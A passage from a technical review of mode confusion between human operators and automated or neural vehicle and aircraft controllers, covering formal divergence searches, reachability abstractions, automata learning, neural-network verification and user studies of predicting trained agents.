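| Consistent behaviour | The same, but using only variables that the driver can see (in this model, the speed) | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The current mode and the driver's action fix the next mode | 8 | 8 |
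| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without an action by the driver | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | 116 | 62 |

One violation of determinism occurs when the car is in Speed Control and the car in front slows down just as the driver presses cancel. The standard doesn't specify which event takes priority, so the car could switch to either Following or Standby. If it switches to Standby but the driver thinks it is in Following, the driver will leave the braking to a system that has stopped controlling the speed. Byrnes and Sturton propose giving system errors the highest priority, then the driver's inputs, and then automatic changes.

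They judged whether each confusion was dangerous by combining it with eight traffic situations, in which the driver wants to go straight or change lanes while the cars in front and behind speed up or slow down. A table lists what an ideal driver would do for each mode he might think the car is in. After 1.5 seconds, the modelled driver realises his mistake and corrects it. A confusion counts as dangerous if it leads to a crash from some starting conditions that would otherwise have been safe.

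The total of 62 is a count of confusions that could matter in very tight traffic, and it is little guide to how often they would cause accidents. The cars start 4.5 metres apart and may be travelling at up to 40 metres per second, fast enough to cover that distance in about a ninth of a second.

Not all of the 116 violations are defects. Adaptive cruise control is supposed to change between Speed Control and Following on its own, so it violates the last property when it works as intended. Byrnes and Sturton would have the display make that change clear. The violations of determinism are more serious, because even a driver who had memorized the standard would have to rely on the display.

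### Surprises while the outer mode stays the same

Suppose a manufacturer replaces Speed Control and Following with one neural network that does both jobs. The outer logic would then have one mode, Engaged, instead of two. Byrnes and Sturton traced four of the violations they found to unclear switching between Speed Control and Following, and all four would disappear from the count. But the car would still sometimes slow for the vehicle ahead and sometimes hold its speed, and the driver would still need to know which to expect.

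Their table of driver actions shows what is lost. If the car in front slows and the driver wants to go straight on, he does nothing in Following and brakes in Speed Control. An analyst couldn't fill in that row for Engaged without knowing what the network will do. A low number of violations may therefore mean only that the outer modes are coarse. The search covers who is in charge of the car but misses every surprise that occurs while the network stays in charge, such as unexpected braking on an open road.

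An engineer could split Engaged into smaller modes so that the model covers some of these surprises. The system must then choose among them, and if it uses a learned predictor to do so, the predictor's errors become mode changes that the driver can't foresee.

Byrnes and Sturton's properties could show how serious this is. The F1/10 car's predictor satisfies determinism, because the same stored mode and the same scan always give the same next mode. Consistent behaviour is harder to satisfy if the analyst treats the 21 distances as hidden variables and uses only events a person can see, such as the car entering a bend. The predictor then violates it wherever two scans that a person couldn't tell apart lead to different modes. A program can check the cruise control standard's short table of transitions for such cases, but for the predictor it would have to search the space of scans.

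## Whether an exhaustive search can be run on a learned controller

A program can't visit every possible laser scan one at a time, the way Murphi visited the states of an autopilot. Positions and speeds raise the same problem, and researchers on cockpit automation faced it before anyone asked about neural policies. Rushby's early models avoided it by leaving out the aircraft. Later work added the aircraft's motion, either by computing which states are safe or by writing crude rules for how the aircraft moves.

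### Safe regions as discrete states

In *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (2002), Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues examined whether a cockpit display gives a pilot enough information to land safely or to break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). They described the aircraft's state by its speed, flight path angle and altitude, and each autopilot mode set limits on these quantities. For each mode, they computed the safe states, from which the autopilot can keep the aircraft within the limits. To do this, they worked backwards in time from the states outside the limits and ruled out every state from which the aircraft will leave the limits whatever the autopilot does.

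They then divided the states by whether each was safe for landing and for a go-around, and treated each part as one discrete state. This gave them a finite state machine to run alongside a state machine of the display, as in divergence analysis but with the display in place of the mental model. They looked for three kinds of fault: the aircraft enters an unsafe state while the display shows a safe one, the aircraft makes a change that the display doesn't show, or the display shows a change that the aircraft can't make.

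*Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) generalised the method and illustrated it with a car approaching a traffic light that turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The intersection is 10 metres long. The car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and accelerate at 2, and its maximum speed is 24 metres per second.

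At 24 metres per second, the car travels 36 metres before the driver reacts and another 72 while braking, so it needs at least 108 metres to stop. It travels 96 metres in 4 seconds, so it can clear the intersection only from 86 metres or less. Between 86 and 108 metres, it will run the red light whatever the driver does. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 27.5 metres to stop and can get across from up to about 36, so between those distances the driver can either stop or go. Every combination of distance and speed therefore belongs to one of four regions: the driver can only stop, can only go, can do either, or can do neither. Oishi and colleagues turned these regions into discrete states, added the transitions between them, and reduced the result to a dashboard display with five messages, such as "Accelerate or Brake" and "Unsafe".

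For a more realistic landing, the same procedure produced a machine with 111 states. It showed that from some states the pilot can land safely but can't go around safely. Oishi and colleagues report that the method correctly predicted problems in an airliner simulator, though they give no figures.

Matni and Oishi, in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, extended the method in 2008 to situations in which the pilot and the autopilot control the aircraft's pitch at the same time. A safe set then depends on what the pilot does, so they computed three:

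- A state is *safe* if the aircraft stays within its limits even when the pilot works against it, using up to a quarter of the available range of input.
- It is *marginally safe* if the aircraft stays within its limits when the pilot does nothing.
- It is *recoverably safe* if the pilot could keep the aircraft within its limits by acting as precisely as a machine.

They applied this to the 1994 accident at Nagoya, in which the crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally triggered a go-around while landing manually. The crew used the elevators to push the nose down, while the automation moved the horizontal stabiliser to push it up. When the crew gave up the landing and pulled up, the elevators and stabiliser both pushed the nose up, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled. In the model, the return to manual control immediately takes the aircraft from safe to marginally safe, although its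 motion has not yet changed. According to Matni and Oishi, the crew knew that the aircraft was out of trim but not how this limited what they could do. They therefore had roughly the right mode but misunderstood what could follow from it. The model uses the dynamics of a DC-8, so it matches the accident only qualitatively.

Oishi and colleagues assume that the autopilot gives the best possible command whenever the aircraft reaches the edge of a safe set. No controller, trained or programmed, can save the modelled aircraft once it is outside the set, but a trained network might also give a poor command inside the set and cause the aircraft to leave it. To find out where the network itself keeps the aircraft safe, an analyst has to replace the best command with the network's own.

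The number of variables is another obstacle. The landing analysis, with three continuous variables, took under an hour on a coarse grid and up to a day on a finer one. Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points, and the racing policy has twenty inputs.

### Crude rules about motion

Rushby later took part in work that criticised his earlier models on this point. Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, point out that these models contain no aircraft. The models compare what the pilot expects with the state of the autopilot, which the pilot may not know. They argue that a true surprise is a difference between the pilot's mental model and what the aircraft actually does. Rushby (2016) generalises this in a lecture, *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*. People form expectations about the plant, meaning the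 physical thing under control. They care whether the car goes the right way or whether the vacuum cleaner uses the brush or the hose, so the analyst should look for differences between what they expect of the plant and what it does.

Including the aircraft normally means including its equations of motion, and in 2011 the available tools could seldom handle more than five continuous variables. Bass and colleagues avoided the equations by using relational abstraction, which relates the current values of the quantities to their values at any later time in the same mode. For example, if the pitch angle is positive and nothing else changes, the altitude will be higher later. This relation doesn't specify how much higher, or when. Such precision seemed unnecessary because a pilot can only roughly simulate the flight mentally.

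They tried this on an old protection against excessive speed in Airbus aircraft. The autopilot could follow a descent angle set by the crew even if the aircraft flew faster than the selected speed. If the aircraft exceeded its maximum safe speed, the autopilot changed mode by itself and flew towards the altitude set on the control panel. During an approach, crews usually set the altitude they would need for a go-around, so the aircraft could switch from a gentle descent to a climb at maximum thrust.

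The modelled pilot has three mental modes: climb, descend and level. An alarm goes off if the mental mode is "descend" and the altitude rises by more than 90 in one step, a threshold that Bass and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. A solver then looks for a sequence of states *s*<sub>0</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*k*</sub> that satisfies

*I*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ∧ *T*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>) ∧ ¬(*P*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *P*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>))

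*I* holds for permitted starting states, *T* for permitted steps, and *P* for states where the alarm is silent. The variables can be real numbers, so the solver covers infinitely many altitudes and speeds without listing them. It starts with *k* = 1 and increases *k* until it finds a solution or reaches a limit of 20.

The first solution took a fraction of a second and was absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, just past the limit of 400, because no rule prevented it. Later it fell to zero while the aircraft climbed. Bass and colleagues then limited changes in airspeed to 10 per step, tied altitude more closely to pitch, and ran the search again:

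| Step | Autopilot mode | Airspeed | Maximum speed | Altitude | Pilot's mental mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | other | 200 | 400 | 3,000 | level |
| 2 | descent angle | 201 | 400 | 2,989 | descend |
| 3 | descent angle | 200 | 180 | 2,988 | descend |
| 4 | climb | 201 | 180 | 2,989 | descend |
| 5 | climb | 200 | 180 | 2,990 | descend |
| 6 | climb | 190 | 180 | 3,291 | descend |

Before step 3, the pilot extends the flaps, which lowers the maximum speed to 180. The aircraft is now too fast, and the altitude on the panel is 3,291, so the autopilot begins to climb. This sequence of events is believable, but the aircraft's motion is still unrealistic. In the last step it rises by 301 with its nose almost level, because the new rules set a minimum climb for each pitch angle but no maximum.

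Rushby and his collaborators reproduced the scenario in a more detailed simulation. The scenario also resembles an incident involving an Airbus A310 near Paris on 24 September 1994, and Airbus changed the protection after several such incidents. Bass and colleagues chose the case because they already knew it, so their result shows that crude rules can be enough to find a real surprise, but not how often they would be enough to find a new one.

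### Expected and actual motion

The alarm in this analysis refers only to the pilot's mental mode and the altitude, not to the autopilot's mode. This suggests a further reply to the sceptic, though none of these works applies it to neural networks. An analyst could compare the motion a person expects with the motion that occurs, without referring to the controller's modes. A network without modes would then be no harder to analyse this way than an autopilot. The person's mental model may still have modes, such as "descend".

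The reply fits Bass and colleagues' model surprisingly well. They left the autopilot's control laws almost entirely open, so the solver could use any law that satisfied a few rules. In climb mode, for example, the law must never command a negative pitch. A neural network that satisfied this rule could replace the control law within that mode without changing the analysis.

But taking modes out of the alarm condition doesn't remove the need for them in the machine model, because the model's rules depend on modes. "Pitch is never negative" holds in climb mode but would be false for the autopilot as a whole. Without modes, the analyst needs rules that hold in every situation. For a car, these might be little more than the limits of its brakes and engine. A search would then report that the car could accelerate whenever its driver expects it to slow down, which is true of almost any car and doesn't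 help the analyst.

However, any set of situations can be a mode in this role if the analyst can state a true and useful rule about how the vehicle moves in them. The mode needs no name, natural boundary or counterpart in the network's memory. It could be a cluster, an activation region, or a range of speeds and distances that the analyst has chosen. If the range is too large for a useful rule, she can divide it.

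Finding true rules is harder for a network than for an aircraft. Bass and colleagues asserted their rules from their knowledge of flight, and they concede that the one about pitch and altitude can fail in a downdraught. A false rule excludes something the aircraft can do, so the search may miss a surprise. Nobody has comparable prior knowledge of what a trained network will command, so each rule about the network requires either a proof or many tests.

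### A car-follower with three modes

An invented example shows how the search would work and how much depends on the source of the machine model. Suppose a manufacturer trains a network to control a car's speed on a motorway, and an analyst summarises the result in three modes. In Cruise, the lane ahead is empty and the car holds a set speed. In Follow, it keeps pace with the car ahead. In Drop Back, which begins when another car cuts in, it lets the gap grow again. Each entry in the table gives the car's motion after an event and the mode that follows:

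| Event | In Cruise | In Follow | In Drop Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car appears ahead | slows; Follow | cannot occur | cannot occur |
| Another car cuts in | cannot occur | slows; Drop Back | slows; Drop Back |
| The car ahead speeds up | cannot occur | speeds up; Follow | keeps its speed; Follow |
| The lane ahead clears | cannot occur | speeds up; Cruise | speeds up; Cruise |

The driver's mental model has only Cruise and Follow. The driver expects the car to slow when another car cuts in and then keep following, and to speed up whenever the car ahead does.

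A search for the shortest divergence tries all sequences of one event, then all sequences of two, and so on. Both models start in Cruise, where only one event is possible. A car appears ahead, the car slows as expected, and both models move to Follow. Each of the three possible second events also produces the expected motion. After a cut-in, however, the machine is in Drop Back and the mental model is still in Follow. From there, if the car ahead speeds up, the machine keeps its speed and the driver expects it to accelerate. The shortest sequence that separates the models is therefore:

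1. A car appears ahead.
2. Another car cuts in.
3. The car ahead speeds up.

The driver might think that the system has lost the car ahead and press the accelerator just when the gap is too small. She has no earlier sign that anything is wrong, because the system's mode first differs from the one she expects at the second event, but the car's motion doesn't differ from what she expects until the third. An analyst who compares only motion can still see the second event, because the search returns the whole sequence.

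The search is trivial because it visits only three combinations of machine mode and mental mode, but it is difficult to know whether the table is correct.

### Refutation and verification

Suppose a verification program has produced the table by proving which motions are possible for each entry. Such proofs are often imprecise, and for Follow the program might prove only that the car either speeds up or keeps its speed when the car ahead accelerates. The model then allows everything the car can do and possibly more, which makes it an over-approximation like Rushby's loose model of the autopilot. The search would report a divergence after two events, because the model allows the car to keep its speed in ordinary following. If the real car never does so, this is a false alarm. The analyst could remove it by dividing Follow into short and long gaps and having the program produce a separate proof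 for each. If a complete search of an over-approximation finds no divergence, the car has none, provided the model of the car and its surroundings is sound.

Now suppose the analyst has filled in the table from recordings. She can check any divergence the search reports by replaying its events in the simulator. If the car behaves as predicted, the divergence is real, however poor the rest of the table is. She could conclude much less from a search that found no divergence. If no recording contained a cut-in followed by the car ahead speeding up, she would probably not have noticed Drop Back. Her machine model would then match the driver's mental model exactly, so the search would find no divergence.

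| Machine model | If the search finds a divergence | If a complete search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything the car can do, and possibly more | It may be a false alarm | The car has none |
| Contains only recorded runs of the car | It is real | Other runs may still diverge |
| Generalises from recorded runs | It needs a replay | Other runs may still diverge |

The search may also be incomplete. Bass and colleagues limited theirs to 20 steps, so even if their program had found nothing, a surprise at step 21 would still have been possible. A limited search is enough for refutation, which only has to find one violation. Verification has to rule out violations after any number of steps, and the same tools can sometimes do this with *k*-induction. The program first checks that the condition holds for the first *k* steps. It then checks that any *k* consecutive steps that satisfy the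 condition can be followed only by another step that satisfies it. If both checks succeed, the condition always holds. If the second fails, the analyst doesn't yet know whether the car can violate the condition, because the program may have started from states that the car never reaches.

Replaying each reported trace is essential even when the table is nearly right, and it takes little time for a simulated car. Suppose each transition is correct 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent. A six-step trace is then correct with a probability of 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 89 percent. That figure doesn't apply to the traces a search reports, because the search selects traces that end in a disagreement, and errors in the table cause disagreements. If the real car always did what the driver expected, about 11 percent of six-step traces would still contain an error, and every divergence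 the search reported would come from one of them. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a badly drawn boundary for Drop Back affects every trace that crosses it.

Runs of the car can also provide a statistical bound without any table. If a fraction *p* of all runs contain a divergence, the chance that *n* independent runs contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 3,000 runs and *p* at 0.1 percent, this chance is about 5 percent, so 3,000 runs without a divergence bound the rate at about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound is useful and needs no assumptions about modes, but a fleet that makes a million similar trips a day could still surprise up to 1,000 drivers daily. A bound of 0.01 percent would take 30,000 runs without a divergence.

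The bound also holds only for traffic like that in the tests. If the three events in the example occur in that order in one run out of 10,000, then 3,000 runs have about a 26 percent chance of including that sequence. A search through a good table finds it immediately, however rarely it occurs.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Recordings miss rare sequences because nobody chose the events in them. Active automata learning uses a program to select the events instead. The classic algorithm, Angluin's L\*, treats a system as a black box that can be reset at any time. It sends in a sequence of events, records the responses, and uses them to select the next sequence.

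Applied to the car-follower, L\* would keep a table with a row for each sequence of events tried and a column for each continuation. Each cell contains the car's response. The continuation "the car ahead speeds up" makes the car accelerate after "a car appears", but keep its speed after "a car appears, another cuts in". Because the two rows differ, L\* treats them as different states of the car. It has found Drop Back without looking inside the network. This way of identifying states is close to Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of a state as a potential future behaviour, except that L\* compares only the continuations it has tried.

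The program keeps adding sequences until two conditions hold. One further event must always lead to a row that is already in the table, and sequences with the same row must still share a row after the same event. The program then builds a state machine with one state for each distinct row and asks whether this machine is equivalent to the car. If it isn't, the program needs a sequence on which the two differ, which it adds to the table before continuing. If the system is a finite-state machine, the process ends with an exact copy, provided that something can answer the equivalence question correctly. Usually nothing can, so researchers compare the two on many random sequences instead, which leaves the learned machine open to the same kind of doubt as any other sampled model.

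Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, used L\* to learn a simulated human driver, not a neural controller, in a car-following task. The simulated driver follows rules from cognitive psychology for perception, memory and decision-making. Its input was one of four levels of time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed, and its output was an acceleration. The learned machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of the four levels in every state. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested equivalence with random walks. They consider exact learning infeasible because no finite-state machine can represent everything the driver model can do.

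They then used the learned machine to build an automatic safety controller. Its guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as the machine predicts. They therefore planned to test the controller against the full driver model and feed any failures back into the learning, but had not yet done so.

Events are harder to choose for a neural car controller than in this study, because "the car ahead speeds up" covers gentle and violent acceleration at many different gaps. If the learner always uses the same acceleration, the resulting machine is valid for that acceleration. If it picks one at random each time, the same sequence may produce different responses, and the deterministic version of L\* that Hajnorouzi and colleagues used allows only one response per cell. Variants exist for probabilistic and nondeterministic systems, but from their machines the analyst learns only that several responses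 are possible, or how often each occurs.

The learner must also query the whole simulated car, not just the network, because a memoryless network on its own would always appear to have a single state. Drop Back exists only because the cut-in has left a short gap, which is part of the traffic rather than the network.

### Proofs for a neural highway controller

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a network that drives a simulated car in a single lane by choosing to brake, do nothing or accelerate. They proved that a certain rule prevents collisions, then checked whether the network always follows it, without trying to list the network's states.

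They explain the idea with a toy car that has to stay at a positive position *p*. Its controller can choose any velocity *v* and chooses again after at most *T* seconds. The rule is

*p* + *Tv* > 0

If *p* is 10 metres and *T* is half a second, the rule allows the controller to choose any velocity above −20 metres per second. If every choice obeys the rule, *p* is still positive at the next choice, where the same argument applies. The car therefore stays safe forever with any type of controller, which a search limited to 20 steps can't prove.

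The rule for the real problem is that the car must always be able to stop behind the car ahead, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second, the rear car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder, and the front car might brake at 9. The rear car needs up to 90 metres to stop and the front one could stop in 50, so the distance between their positions must be more than 40 metres plus one car length. When the network chooses not to brake, the rule also allows for the distance the rear car will cover before the network's next decision. Prebet and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that this rule prevents collisions on trips of any length, even when reaction times and braking forces vary within bounds.

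A verification program then checked the trained network, without sampling, for every combination of positions and speeds from which the car could still stop in time. The run took 3.6 hours, and the network failed. The results include 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default environment. In one, the car would have avoided the crash by braking. A second, improved network also failed.

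So an exhaustive search can be run on at least some neural car controllers, even without modes. This search covered only a car following another in one lane, and assumed that any cars further ahead were each faster than the one behind them. The proof also relied on the physics of braking, which gave Prebet and colleagues a rule that is easy to state and strong enough to guarantee safety forever.

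They had two other ways to use the rule while the car is driving. A monitor replaces any forbidden action with a safe one, and a shield takes the network's highest-ranked action among those the rule allows. Either would give a guarantee for a network that fails verification, as long as the surroundings behave as modelled. But an override can surprise a driver who doesn't know the rule, because she will see her car brake for no obvious reason.

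The same kind of program could check an expectation instead of a safety rule, such as a driver's belief that her car speeds up whenever the car ahead pulls away. The analyst would search for every combination of gap and speeds in which the car ahead is faster and the network does not accelerate. For the invented car-follower, the search would return a set of short gaps, roughly the situations that the table calls Drop Back, so the analyst would not need to know the mode beforehand. This works for expectations about the next command, provided that the analyst can express them in terms of the network's inputs. An expectation about what the car will do over the next ten seconds is much harder to check, because the analyst would also have to follow how the traffic and the car change during that time.

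Checking commands in this way can miss differences in what the car does. According to the study's written specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, however, it only lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with different settings before their proof applied. An analyst comparing the original network's commands with the driver's expectations would have found agreement whenever both were "brake", even when the car sped up.

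## Whether people's expectations match the modes that are found

The car-follower example assumed that the driver expected two modes. To analyse a real car, an analyst has to find out what drivers expect and describe it in the same terms as the machine model. If an algorithm finds a mode as a region in a space of laser scans, the analyst first has to translate that region into behaviour a driver could expect or overlook, such as the car slowing before a bend.

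### How analysts obtain a mental model

Analysts have derived mental models from training material, interviews and watching people work. Bredereke and Lankenau cite Cañas and colleagues, who surveyed such studies and ran three experiments with 115 people. They gave participants different tasks designed to bring out their knowledge, and drew conclusions about their mental models from the results.

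Each method of finding out what people expect has a weakness. Training material describes what an operator ought to know, and it may leave out much of a learned controller's behaviour because the developers never specified that behaviour. In an interview, people can report only what they can put into words. An observer may see a driver move her foot to the brake when another car cuts in, but may not know whether she expects her car not to slow or never relies on it to. A questionnaire makes it easy to compare many people, but its answer options can suggest distinctions they would not have made.

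Mental models also change as users learn and forget. Bredereke and Lankenau separate a person's long-term knowledge from the smaller working version she uses during a task. A driver might explain correctly at a desk that her car lets the gap grow after a cut-in but, when she is busy in heavy traffic, still expect it to accelerate. Hourizi and Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau summarise, add that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they already assume. The driver could therefore see her car contradict her mental model several times before revising it.

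Bredereke and Lankenau still find imperfect descriptions of mental models useful, because a problem in one person's mental model may also appear in other people's. But as with the wheelchair, if a search finds no surprises, that result holds only for the person whose mental model the search used.

The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* notes that engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, while modelling its operator takes considerably more work. Much of that difference disappears when the machine is a trained network, because the analyst has to infer both models from behaviour. If the two models disagree, either one could be wrong.

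### What to ask people to predict

Stopping a recording and asking someone what the machine will do next is another way to learn what they expect. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning, who try to make trained agents understandable to people, often use such tests. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares the main types.

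In the simplest test, participants predict the agent's next action. This works well in a game with five possible moves but badly with continuous commands, where the experimenter can offer only a selection of answers. The racing drone issues a motor command every 2 milliseconds, and a person who predicted the next one correctly would still know little about where the drone was going. At the other extreme, participants pick the agent's overall goal from a list.

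The sub-goal lies between these two. It is what the agent is trying to do over its next handful of actions, and it is the closest of the three to an operating mode. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label situations by hand. Gyevnar and Towers also describe a counterfactual test, in which participants say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For a driver, this would test whether she knows where the boundary between two modes is.

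A clustering algorithm could supply the missing labels, and the experimenter could ask participants which cluster comes next. But wrong answers would be hard to interpret, because the participants might have misunderstood the machine or the clusters might be arbitrary. It would be safer to tell some participants the current cluster and measure whether this helps them predict events that can be recognised without an algorithm, such as braking.

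### How well people predict trained agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people without AI training to predict the choices of a neural network playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four quadrants of the game map the network would attack, then saw what it did. Some also saw a map of the objects that most influenced the network, some saw bars showing its forecasts of different kinds of reward, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

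Accuracy varied markedly between decision points, and no group showed signs of improving during the session. This is only weak evidence that people could not learn, since the situations changed each time and later ones may have been harder. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group.

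The agent also had something like an undeclared mode. When its health was low and it was about to die, it tended to go on what the researchers call suicide missions. No display indicated the change, but 15 of the 124 participants wrote that the agent behaved differently near death, and ten of these had seen the maps of influential objects. Others may have noticed the change without writing it down. This is a fairly clear case of a trained network with distinct patterns of behaviour that some people can discover and describe.

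In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a test that resembles recognising a mode. They trained networks to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and then ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 participants single moments from the game, each with an explanation, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

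| What the explanation contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent playing on from a similar moment | 53.0% |
| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Its next action, in words | 28.7% |
| A map of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

With the reward forecast, participants did better than chance mainly because of one goal. Only the agent trying to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. Goals whose strategies overlapped were the hardest to tell apart. Even with the videos, participants often mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one, and they identified it correctly only 40.5 percent of the time.

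Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When they saw only the next action, their more confident answers were less often right. How well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. A survey asking drivers whether they understand their car's assistance system could therefore give a misleading picture of what they can predict. The comparison with drivers is limited, though, because participants judged isolated moments of a game, while a driver can watch the same car for months.

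People also differ in how they form expectations from what they have seen. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) considered that a person may assume an agent will do what it did in similar situations, or may infer its goals and work out how it would pursue them. They showed 147 people a short selection of an agent's decisions and had them predict its actions in situations they had not seen. One agent moved around a grid and another chose drugs for simulated HIV patients. People seemed to use different methods in the two settings, and in some cases they predicted better when the selection suited their method.

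The assumption that a mental model is a state machine does not fit every driver. A driver who predicts what the car will do by recalling similar situations has something like a list of modes, provided that she groups situations the same way the policy does. A driver who thinks "it wants to keep a safe gap" has no such list, though she may predict the car's behaviour after a cut-in perfectly well. An analyst could turn her belief into a state machine by working out what it implies for each event, but the driver may never have done this herself.

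### Telling people which strategy the machine is using

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search a damaged building. An engineer agent that follows the "Rescue" strategy clears rubble as soon as it finds it, while one that follows "Search" explores every room first. In some situations, both strategies lead to the same action at first but different actions at the next step. An observer who assumes the wrong strategy sees no sign of the mistake until then, much like the user in Bredereke and Lankenau's *a*, *b*, *a*, *a* example.

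The researchers fitted a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour. For each action, they had a language model put into words the rules that led to it in the tree. They showed 29 university students part of a run and asked them to predict the agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one.

The explanations based on the tree multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about four, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 80 percent. Explanations written by a human expert did not do significantly better or worse. Explanations that a language model produced from raw recordings did much worse, and apparently left people less accurate than they were with no explanation.

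Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest support for the idea that a short list of modes helps people. However, Zhang and colleagues sampled the behaviour in their datasets from hand-written policies, so the strategies were built in. The result supports telling people about modes that exist, but leaves open whether a trained network has any.

A test with GPT-4 in place of people suggests what can go wrong when an agent changes mode. Without the tree's rules, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was following Rescue. It never identified the Search strategy in the ambiguous situations, but with the rules it did so 90 percent of the time. However, the rules explain only the current action. When a Rescue agent was about to complete what it was doing, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 40 percent of cases with the rules and 65 percent without them. Such an explanation may therefore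 be least useful just as the agent turns to something else, and an operator who relied on it could mispredict what the agent will do next.

The students also could not recognise false statements in the explanations. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but that they liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. If a car displayed the wrong mode in a plausible sentence, its driver might believe it for some time.

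### Braking for no visible reason

Some surprises occur without a change in any mode the machine indicates. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, gives the example of phantom braking, in which a car brakes unexpectedly because it has wrongly detected an obstacle ahead. A 2021 report from the research institute SINTEF covers drivers' experience of phantom braking and the warnings in manufacturers' manuals. If a single network both holds the car's speed and follows other cars, the display can stay on "Engaged" during phantom braking.

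Engineers might call this a fault, and Wen thinks that faults often hide what is really a conflict between a person and a machine. He distinguishes differences in what the two observe, in how they interpret it and in how they act. For observation, he subtracts the human's reading of a quantity from the machine's:

*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>H</sub> = *f*<sub>S</sub> + *f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>H</sub> − *f*<sub>I</sub>

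The terms on the right stand for sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage. If all four are zero, the human and the machine observe the same thing. A network could still receive a correct image of a shadow under a bridge and brake for it, while the driver sees the same shadow and expects to drive on. In Wen's scheme, this would be a difference in interpretation.

Whether such braking is a mode depends on whether it follows a pattern. If the car brakes under most bridges in low sun, an analyst can add a mode with an entry condition, and a driver can learn to expect the braking. If it brakes at random because of sensor noise, the entry condition would be "at any time", and a driver who knew this could only stay alert.

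Drivers may not describe the event in either way, and their description affects what they expect afterwards. A driver who thinks a sensor failed has no reason to change her mental model and might take the car to a garage. If she thinks the car has a cautious way of driving, she will probably look for what triggers it. Wen's paper is conceptual and includes no survey of drivers, so it doesn't show which explanation is more common.

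Other machines provide some indirect evidence. The captain in the altitude-capture incident mistook a mode change for a failure when he said that the capture "didn't arm". A participant in Anderson and colleagues' study did the opposite and explained a defect as a motive. The agent in that study had learned to predict penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked enemies, which the researchers regard as a kind of bug. Only eight participants pointed this out, and one of them wrote that the AI "appears to be afraid" of what a future map might contain. But the researchers had asked for a description of the agent's approach, which invites such an answer, and the participants were not sitting in a car that had just braked.

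### When an update moves a boundary

Even an accurate mental model can become wrong when the manufacturer retrains the network. Suppose a driver has learned that the car-follower enters Drop Back whenever a cut-in leaves a gap of less than 15 metres, and the retrained version enters it below 25 metres. If cut-ins leave gaps spread evenly between 5 and 45 metres, her rule is now wrong for a quarter of them. The dashboard has not changed, and the car behaves as before in the other three quarters, so she may need several surprises to work out what is different.

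An analyst could miss the change too. If she clustered recordings of the new version from scratch, she might get the same three modes, give them the same names and conclude that drivers had nothing to relearn. To detect the change, she has to sort recordings of both versions into one set of categories.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, did this for language models that solve mathematical problems. They did not study vehicle control, but the procedure is general enough to borrow:

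1. Before further training, they generated many answers and turned each into a list of numbers, using the model's internal activations.
2. They clustered these lists and merged clusters that showed the same way of solving a problem. This gave seven candidate strategies, such as working backwards from the answer.
3. They kept the five strategies that the model could be made to use by instruction. Instructions of the same form that named no strategy had a negligible effect.
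4. They froze both the original model that computes the lists and the clusters. As training went on, they assigned new answers to the old clusters.

Without the fourth step, a shift in the clusters could have come from a change in behaviour or only from a change in the measuring instrument. Later versions of the model wrote the new answers, and the frozen original measured them.

Cui and colleagues then compared answers with and without an instruction to use a particular strategy. Let *D*<sub>*t*</sub> be the statistical distance between the two sets of answers at stage *t* of training, and *u*<sub>*t*</sub> the share of uninstructed answers that fall in the strategy's original region. Let *g*<sub>0</sub> be the share of instructed answers that fell there at the start. They calculated

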